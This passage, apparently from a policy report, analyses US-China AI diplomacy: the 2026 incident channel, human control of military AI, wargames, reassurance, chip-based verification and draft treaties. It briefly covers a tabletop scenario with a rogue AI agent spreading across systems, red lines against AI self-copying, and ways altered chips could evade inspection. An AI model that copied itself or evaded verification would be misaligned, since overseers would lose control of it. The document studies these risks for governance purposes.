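| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side would check |
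| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A government dialogue on AI | Its agenda |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent; Vice-Premier He Lifeng | An American proposal for an alert system | Which incidents would qualify |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | The dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

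In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) nevertheless lists AI risks among the areas where the two countries had worked to advance cooperation since Woodside.

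Trump and Xi revived the idea of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but different officials now ran the talks. Bessent and He are economic officials, and Bessent brought the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to the New York meeting, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

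After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments described the results differently. The White House called the new forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and reported that both sides had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Xinhua put it in November. These differences are small, but they show that the two governments had not even settled on a shared name for their subject.

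The gaps in the incident channel are more important. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers on a Saturday night. It isn't clear from the public evidence whether Washington would have to report this, or who in Beijing would answer.

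The Shenzhen agreement is no clearer. Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The broad version would require a person to take part each time an AI system chose a target, while the narrow version would let one general approve an operation and leave the rest to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

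### Where did proposals stop?

The US and Chinese governments announced the incident channel within a week of the US proposing it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials on 20 September and that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted. The longer wait came before the proposal, in the roughly 18 weeks between the Beijing summit and the New York talks. Departments may have spent that time arguing over who should lead, or officials may have wanted something ready for the next summit. Public evidence is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

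A more revealing case is an offer of chips for safety commitments that the United States apparently never made. Chinese officials have repeatedly connected cooperation on AI with access to American technology. Roberts and colleagues note that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that US export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. An American negotiator might therefore have offered some access to chips in return for commitments on safety, much as Norland's package offered computing time to Sudland. But Stanciuc reports that chip controls were not part of the New York proposal, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries were still disputing them at Shenzhen.

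There are hints that bureaucratic politics contributed to this. The Commerce Department, which handles chip controls, tightened them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, with new rules on data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent had earlier said he disagreed with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. If negotiators left chips out because another department was responsible for them, and nobody asked the president whether to include them, that would be the kind of barrier Allison described.

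However, Bessent attributed the limits on chip sales to Trump's own "very firm line" and said all the officials were following the president's instructions. The offer might not have tempted Beijing much, either. The best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips. So this case fails the hoop test for now, because we do not know that both governments would have preferred a trade of chips for safety to the current situation.

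American officials presumably wrote a paper on the options before the New York talks. If they set out the trade in it and explained why Trump should reject it, the omission was a choice. If they left chips out because the Commerce Department handled them, routine would be the more likely explanation.

### What else did the same rivals agree on?

The United States and China have agreed on other issues, so hostility or disorganisation does not prevent all agreement between them. In September they also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to keep working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl.

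These commitments are much more precise than anything the two governments have agreed on AI. This might be because AI agreements are new, while trade officials can copy old texts when they write about coal. But coal also matters less to national power than AI does, and buyers can verify deliveries by counting the tonnes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of what governments would give up.

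Military crisis communications are a better match for the incident channel, since both concern security and rely on one side telling the other about an emergency. The two militaries have much more experience to draw on, so their agreement should be clearer if novelty is the main reason for vagueness. But the September announcement only promised a memorandum, and ABC News described the Chinese statement as light on details. This is weak evidence against the institutional explanation, and it would be stronger if the published memorandum were just as vague.

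The treaty that bans chemical weapons is one test of whether the two countries would accept a demanding agreement in a familiar form. Both have joined it, and it allows international inspectors into their chemical plants, so neither government objects to foreign inspection on principle. But chemical weapons had lost most of their military appeal by the time the treaty took effect in 1997, while both governments expect AI to become more useful. A fair comparison would need a technology that the two countries valued as highly as they now value AI, and there may not be one.

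The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by the United States and China is easy to explain through interests alone. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so both promised to continue what they were doing. The statement may still have been useful, because the Shenzhen agreement extends the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. A precedent may make the next agreement easier to write, even if each agreement goes only slightly further than the last.

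### What happened when leaders intervened?

Leaders have made a difference to whether the two countries talk. The Geneva meeting followed the Woodside summit, and the New York meeting followed the Beijing summit. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing summit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Officials had left the issue alone for two years, but it became part of their regular work within months.

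This looks like a barrier being overcome, but some of these steps might have happened anyway, because governments save announcements for summits. Summits also do not always bring progress on AI. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed on a trade truce but announced no agreement on AI. A researcher would need to know whether either president asked for one. If both did and their officials failed to produce it, we should suspect a barrier. If neither did, the meeting is evidence only of their priorities.

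Leaders can also change what their governments want. Suppose officials resisted an AI dialogue in 2025 because the president opposed it, and supported one in 2026 because he had changed his mind. His change of mind would have removed a conflict of interest. To show that he removed a bureaucratic obstacle instead, we would need evidence that he already wanted the dialogue in 2025.

For stronger limits on AI, this test favours the structural explanation. Trump could order his departments to draft a limit, but he has said publicly that he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. Krasner's criticism of Allison applies here, since blaming the bureaucracy would excuse a choice the president has openly made. Trump may have based that choice on a false assumption about China or the AI race, but to show this, someone would have to identify the assumption and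 show that nobody had checked it.

Biden and Trump disagreed about regulating AI at home, but they reached similar agreements with Xi on government talks and on a role for humans in military decisions. Perhaps American and Chinese interests allow nothing more, whoever is president. Or perhaps the same departments offered both presidents much the same choices. Comparing the archived lists of options that officials prepared in 2024 and 2026 could settle this fairly directly.

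The incident channel will offer a further test between summits. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". If officials can agree on definitions before their presidents meet again, regular working-level contact will have helped the agreement. If the definitions remain unsettled until the next summit and the presidents then quickly agree on them, it will be hard to argue that the countries' interests were the obstacle.

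### Does it matter who wrote the proposal?

In the cases we can see, China supported ideas that Americans had proposed. It accepted the alert system within days of Bessent's offer. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to promise that humans would control nuclear weapons, and Xi endorsed the principle that November. Neither episode rules out reactive devaluation, since Chinese officials might have accepted more, or sooner, if the ideas had been their own. An approaching summit might also have made them more willing to agree.

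A case in the other direction is harder to judge. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said at the White House in September that AI should remain "always under human control". Trump was resisting curbs at the time. Two months later, Bessent listed an agreement on human involvement in military decisions among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The American government may have warmed to a Chinese idea once it could present the idea as its own. But Xi's phrase covered AI in general, while the November agreement covered only its military use. Since the terms changed as well as the government presenting them, we cannot tell which change mattered.

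An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could write a one-page agreement that defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting it, then show it to former officials in both countries. They would tell some officials that Washington had drafted it, others that Beijing had, and the rest that Singapore had. Half of each group would also receive a lawyer's analysis of every clause. If the American officials rated the agreement lower when it was attributed to Beijing, but only without the analysis, they were probably making a reasonable guess that a Chinese draft might contain hidden traps. If they rated it just as low after reading the analysis, they were probably biased.

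The difficulty would be finding enough officials. Suppose that 60 per cent of American officials would accept the text under Washington's name and 45 per cent under Beijing's. Researchers would need about 170 officials in each group, or roughly 340 for this comparison alone, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap. Cerny and Truex's survey reached more people than that, but few of them were officials. A similar study of former officials would be feasible in the United States, but in China it would probably need the government's permission.

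## Testing assumptions and widening the options

A faster clearance process would not help officials who wrongly expect a rival to cheat, or who know of only one kind of agreement. Simulation exercises and unofficial talks between experts might change these officials' beliefs or show them other options. A rival government can also help correct the expectation that it will cheat, by making sacrifices that an aggressor would avoid or by letting others check what it does.

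### Playing out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, each team picks two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides what its AI researchers should work on. Teams commit to their choices before they know the others', and can keep some secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, another roll decides whether the AI is safe.

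Most games had 8 to 12 players and lasted four or five hours. AI companies hosted four games and think tanks or charities hosted seven, while many of the rest were for students and trainees. None of the games took place in China, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

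The facilitators say that the companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of safety concerns. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

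Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Deals drafted hurriedly near the end of a game rarely satisfied both governments. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Government teams also struggled to think of effective policies. This fits the idea of a failure of imagination, although the players had only an afternoon, and a ministry with a year to work on the problem might be more inventive.

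All this comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They did not compare groups that played under different conditions, and some of the racing was built into the rules. For example, companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. We therefore can't infer from the games how likely real governments are to race or cheat.

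The game might still help players question their assumptions. The facilitators had the impression that players came to understand other countries' motives better, but a separate study using surveys and interviews was not yet finished. They also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. If so, we should not expect a mostly Western group to reliably show how Chinese leaders think.

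### Exercises with officials

RAND has run shorter, two-hour exercises that include people with experience of government. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine crisis scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. Participants usually play the president's national security advisers and discuss courses of action that their staff have prepared.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a hypothetical cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials. At first nobody knows who is responsible for the attack. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should act to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China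 to stop the agent from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, covers six sessions that begin with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has got there first. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The group wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last.

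The exercise therefore identified an assumption that affects policy and that analysts could examine before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten sessions on an AI-designed virus, with 119 people, advice also depended on basic judgements about the technology, including whether AI transforms the biological threat or only adds to it. But none of these findings shows that taking part changed anyone's mind.

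In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The participants needed help from other countries but found negotiations too slow, and wanted international arrangements they could activate quickly. Officials who find in a simulated crisis that no agreement exists may be more willing to work on one afterwards.

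The hosts of a workshop can influence what participants conclude. In March 2025, about 30 people, including Canadian security and intelligence officials, met in Ottawa to consider several possible futures for AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude in *AI National Security Scenarios* that rival AI powers will probably need to cooperate. However, they note that their report does not necessarily reflect every participant's views, and the initiative that co-hosted the workshop exists to advance international governance of AI.

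An exercise can also reinforce an assumption it should test. RAND's participants could debate how to respond to a Chinese crash programme, but the scenario did not let them question whether one existed. The public evidence up to October 2026 does not show that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, so officials may leave such an exercise more confident that there is a race than they should be. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of advanced AI. It also wants diplomatic channels with China, and governments do need plans for bad outcomes. But officials who rehearse only intervention will know much more about intervening than about reaching an agreement.

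Organisers could reduce this problem by running the same crisis with two groups. They would tell one that China had started a crash programme, and the other that intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it had. If both groups gave the same advice, the assumption would matter less than people think. Each group could also write its own list of options before the staff presented theirs. Comparing the groups' lists with the staff's would show whether the prepared options had narrowed the discussion.

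### How American experts spread the idea of arms control

Networks of experts can develop an idea for years before any government wants it. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American "epistemic community" (a network of specialists who share knowledge and beliefs about how their subject works) had a key role in making nuclear arms control an international practice. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations about such a war depended on these specialists' theories and models.

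One of their main ideas was that enemies could both gain from limiting their weapons while remaining enemies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the economist Thomas Schelling for the underlying point that in war one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. This idea led to some unfamiliar proposals. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so both countries might be safer with fewer defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when Robert McNamara put it to him in 1967, but five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

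It is hard to say how much persuasion contributed to this change. Both countries also wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defence, and Soviet leaders may have feared losing it. Adler's narrower claim, quoted in a reader's notes, *adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), is more convincing. He says that studying the experts helps to explain why the superpowers thought of cooperation as arms control in the first place. Two governments that wanted to avoid nuclear war could have tried many things, and a limit on defences was not an obvious choice.

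Experts still need governments to act on their ideas. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (Spanish translation), Adler and Haas (1992) suggest that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create.

### From experts to ministries

An idea can reach a government when the people who hold it take jobs there, as several American arms control specialists did under President Kennedy. A trusted adviser can also pass it on. In the 1980s the American physicist Frank von Hippel worked with his Soviet colleague Evgeny Velikhov to advise Mikhail Gorbachev on the technical basis for ending the nuclear arms race. Or an expert can approach the right official directly, as Thomas Neff did with his uranium plan.

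The best route depends on how open the government is. In a closed system, outsiders have trouble reaching the leader, but the leader can act quickly once persuaded. More outsiders can get a hearing in an open system, but more departments and legislators also have the chance to object.

For AI, a prominent attempt to build such a network is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computer science's Turing Award. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for funds to support research on AI safety and verification.

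It is much harder to show that a government did anything because of such talks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says that unofficial dialogues helped lay the groundwork for the official US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Geneva talks produced no commitment. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the two delegations were badly matched, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese side might have had nobody to assess a technical proposal from the scientists' meetings.

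The incident channel of September 2026 looks like a better candidate. Before the Beijing summit that May, Tech Policy Press had endorsed a call by Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings, for official communication channels on AI risks and limited sharing of information about incidents. But crisis lines are an old idea that officials could easily have thought of themselves. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also proposed that the September dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. To trace the channel to any of these people, we would need evidence such as a government draft that repeated an unusual detail from their work. The public evidence suggests that unofficial talks helped governments to meet, but it does not link any particular AI commitment to those talks.

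Ministries also need the capacity to use what experts give them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that some agency has to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next steps. Without one, it argues, support from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Even if scientists from both countries agreed on how to recognise a dangerous model, there might be no office able to run the test.

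Experts can be naive about politics as well. Scientists from Norland and Sudland might design a joint laboratory in a weekend because nobody from the trade ministry or the security service was there to object. Niels Bohr's meetings with Roosevelt and Churchill achieved little beyond raising suspicion of Bohr. Experts can also share a technical mistake, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have made one when it relied on denatured fuel. A government may also choose participants who will repeat its official position or bring home useful information. Including former officials would help with the politics, but it would probably slow agreement and lead to less adventurous ideas.

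### Why an expensive gesture may prove nothing

Reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one's intentions are limited. Suppose Norland is about to gain a lead in AI that would let it override Sudland's sovereignty. A restrained Norland would not do this, but an aggressive Norland would gain 100 by doing it. Sudland doesn't know which kind it faces and is thinking of attacking first, in which case each side would lose 30.

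Norland could try to show goodwill by giving Sudland an expensive gift. If the gift prevented the war, a restrained Norland would be willing to spend up to 30 on it. An aggressive Norland would be willing to spend up to 130, because it would avoid the war and could dominate Sudland later. It would therefore match any gift that a restrained Norland would give, and Sudland would learn nothing from the gift.

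Norland could instead place a deposit with a neutral country, which would keep the money only if Norland attacked. A restrained Norland would get its deposit back. An aggressive Norland would lose the deposit by attacking, so a deposit above 100 would leave it with no reason to attack. Both kinds of Norland might offer the deposit, so Sudland still couldn't tell which kind it faced, but it would have less need to know.

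Liam Patell and Oliver Guest reach the same conclusion with a formal model in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Costs that a state bears whatever it does later are poor evidence of restraint, whether it bears them at once or in instalments. Costs that depend on its later behaviour, such as damage to its reputation or the loss of a deposit, are better evidence.

Even these costs may not be enough. If AI raised Norland's gain from dominating Sudland from 100 to 1,000, the old deposit would no longer deter it. Norland's intentions could also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may want more as more becomes possible. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

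### What the United States could offer

The paper suggests several measures for the United States. At least weak forms of the first three in the table would need no major technical breakthrough. The others are much more speculative.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | It gives the rival repeated evidence of American aims | Friendly words cost an aggressor almost nothing |
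| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems are trained to follow | The systems would be more likely to refuse to help override another state | Developers cannot make AI systems follow such rules reliably |
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Ignoring Congress would carry a political cost | Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary |
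| Keep many American AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked | The loss might be too small to deter an attack, or the United States might take the chips back |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | They could not start a war | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Disable key American military assets automatically after an American first strike | The United States would be punished for attacking | A false alarm could leave it defenceless |

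Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the most speculative measures today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. These measures would also be new, so officials would be slow to consider them even if the engineering worked. Deposits of this kind have little precedent, although the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included penalties that would return automatically unless the UN Security Council voted to stop them.

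Weak measures could still matter, because a rival does not have to be certain that it is safe to hold back from attacking. Suppose Sudland would lose 100 if Norland dominated it and 30 in a war to prevent this. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. Sudland thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a decisive lead in AI is possible, a 70 per cent chance that Norland would get it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that Norland would then use it to dominate Sudland. Together these make the chance of domination 39 per cent, so Sudland attacks. If diplomacy and new laws reduced the chance that Norland would use its lead this way to 60 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to 29 per cent and Sudland would hold back.

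One objection is that restraint rewards an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be restraining itself for its own benefit, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. They accept that once the United States had shown it could bind itself, rivals might press it for promises that go well beyond respect for sovereignty.

A signal may also frighten the country it is meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced tighter rules for secret AI weapons, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. Officials who accept Jervis's deterrence model may see restraint as weakness. A government could use unofficial talks before making an offer to ask what the other side would find convincing. The answer might be self-serving, but it would at least show which measures the other side would dismiss.

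### Letting chips provide the evidence

Verification can make an agreement acceptable to a government that remains suspicious. Sudland's cabinet put the chance that Norland would cheat at 35 per cent. The package was worth 52 to Sudland if Norland kept its word and 12 if it cheated, an average of 38, so the cabinet rejected it because having no agreement was worth 40. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all cheating early enough to leave Sudland with 36 in those cases. Cheating would then leave Sudland with 24 on average, and it should accept the package at any chance of cheating below 43 per cent, which includes the cabinet's original estimate.

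AI chips might provide some of this evidence. Onni Aarne and James Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips with an extra processor that lets others check claims about what each chip has done or will do. A protective enclosure would detect tampering. In principle, a government could use such chips to show that it had kept to a limit on training without handing over its models.

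But rivals would also have to trust the chips. A government might suspect a hidden weakness in anything the other side designed, just as some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Each side could also make its own processor. Every device would then contain both and lock itself if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the cost of security from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the price of a chip.

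If inspectors took apart one in every thousand devices leaving the factories, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 secretly altered devices. With 100 altered devices, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would need many altered devices, so it would run a serious risk of being caught. But a thief might need only one to copy a finished model out of the system, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want cameras and inspectors in the factories, and devices allocated to customers at random.

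None of this would reveal ordinary chips that a state had stockpiled or made in secret. Governments would need a register of chips, factories and data centres, and intelligence agencies would have to look for anything missing from it. The technology is also not ready, and *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, cites an estimate that it might take several years to develop.

The hardest thing to check is what a model would do. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements like this, which experts from either side can repeat. AI has no accepted equivalent. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence about its dangers that all experts would accept.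 Even if they did, someone with access to the model could retrain it cheaply after the inspection.

An agreement that limits how much computation a training run may use is easier to verify than one that bans models with dangerous abilities. But the limit also covers some harmless models and misses any dangerous ones that developers learn to train with less computation. Negotiators can start with a commitment that chips could help verify, and fund research on how to verify the others.

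## Preparing an unfamiliar agreement for adoption

Officials who have thought of a good agreement and judged the rival correctly still have to get it through their own government. Drafting takes months, departments have to approve the text, and leaders may lose interest before it reaches them. Governments could do some of this work in advance, or choose agreements that need fewer approvals.

### Texts, triggers and mandates

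Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, who made Chatham House's case that interests block a strong AI agreement, also plan for those interests changing. Their paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a major AI disaster could briefly make governments willing to accept rules they now refuse. It recommends having draft treaties, emergency powers and responsible offices ready before such a disaster.

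Wilkinson and colleagues' example of a ready text is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, existed years before governments agreed on the change in Kigali in 2016. But they attribute the timing to a shift in politics, not a disaster, and the draft amended a treaty governments already ran. Kigali is therefore good evidence that having a text ready saves time, but weaker evidence that a crisis would lead governments to adopt an unfamiliar one.

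Under the plan, officials would settle a draft's main obligations and wording in advance. They would divide the text into parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. They would leave some of the hardest questions for later, including how to share the burden and how much sovereignty to give up. The Soviet and American governments failed to agree on similar questions in 1946, so having a text ready might mainly save time on the easier questions.

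Clearing a draft agreement in advance could help countries conclude it while a disaster still holds leaders' attention. Suppose that attention lasts eight months. Norland needs four months to draft an agreement, five to clear it with its departments and six to negotiate the hard parts with Sudland, or 15 in all. If it has a draft ready, it still needs 11 months, which is too long. If its departments have also cleared the draft, only the six months of negotiation remain. This saves time only if the departments don't reopen their objections once the agreement becomes real. They might well reopen them, because a department loses nothing by approving a hypothetical text.

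A trigger is a condition, written into law beforehand, that gives a government emergency powers as soon as it is met. Ministers could then demand data from AI companies, or temporarily restrict an AI system, without first persuading every department that there was an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and public scrutiny to limit these powers.

One proposal would give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal mandate to respond to crises. An institute with that mandate could act on a warning sent through the new US-China incident channel. Some international bodies could prepare without any treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to market shocks caused by AI.

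### Three past crises

Wilkinson and colleagues draw their advice from interviews with crisis experts and from three earlier crises.

| Crisis | What was ready | What followed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007-08 | Central banks, finance ministries and international forums | Bailouts, a new Financial Stability Board to replace a weaker forum, and tougher rules on bank capital | A real say for poorer countries |
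| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A software fix and a new British cyber security centre | Reforms in Britain, but little international change | An international body with authority to act |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its emergency procedures | A patchwork of national policies | Enforcement powers, trust and an agreed account of the origin |

The financial crisis hit every major economy at once. Regulators understood how trouble spread from bank to bank and could act quickly through existing institutions. Countries outside the main negotiations had to accept rules that others had written, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that people still dispute how well the response worked.

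WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had prepared and released a fix two months earlier, but nobody had made sure that organisations installed it, and many had not. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. The attack stopped spreading on its first evening, when an independent researcher bought a web domain.

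Of the three cases, COVID-19 is the hardest to square with the argument for preparation. The WHO had a procedure for declaring an international emergency and used it in January 2020, but countries acted separately and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this partly to weak institutions and partly to disputes over where the virus came from and which experts to believe. Governments have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its guidance on issues such as fair access to vaccines is missing or non-binding.

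An AI disaster involving the United States and China could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. If an AI system crippled American hospitals and investigators suspected a Chinese developer, the harm would be one-sided and the cause disputed. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and international teams of technical experts. They think such teams should start among allies, but the Chinese government might not believe the findings of a team of American allies.

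The three crises also differ in too many ways to show how much preparation contributed to each result. A better test would compare similar crises, such as outbreaks of the same disease in countries with and without emergency plans.

### Two draft treaties

Researchers have already drafted texts that a government could keep ready for later use. Scholefield and colleagues end their review of proposals by recommending a "conditional AI safety treaty", which they set out as a list of provisions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation.

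| | Conditional treaty | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a halt | Safety institutes find that a model poses unacceptable risk | The agreement takes effect, with no further trigger |
| Limit on training | Audits above a threshold that the institutes would set | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring above 10²² |
| Stages | No fixed stages, though some audits and reporting could start now | Six, from a joint declaration to the safe building of superintelligence |
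| What states accept | Audits of developers, reports from cloud companies, inspections and a duty to enforce pauses | Foreign inspectors at training sites, monitored chips, limits on research and a costly exit |
| Main models | Nuclear safety audits, banks' checks on customers and chemical weapons inspections | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and US-Soviet arms treaties |

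The conditional treaty would let a pause begin before anyone was hurt, because its trigger is a test result. But test results can be hard to interpret. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, and a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that experts work backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. If governments agreed on such tests beforehand, they would have less to argue about when a model reached the treaty's threshold.

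Governments would also have to agree on whose institute judges a model. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the United States might have to rely on a Chinese institute's judgment of a Chinese model. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

The superintelligence agreement needs no such verdict, but governments would have to accept strict obligations from the first day. They would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The agreement would ban new training runs as small as a quarter of the size of the one that produced DeepSeek's R1 model, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized run in writing. States would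 also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept the full agreement, so they sketch a gradual route to it. The two governments would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips and share information. Next they would open secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would follow, and the world would use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely before anyone did. Scher and colleagues call this route hypothetical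 and do not specifically recommend it.

### Does borrowing make adoption easier?

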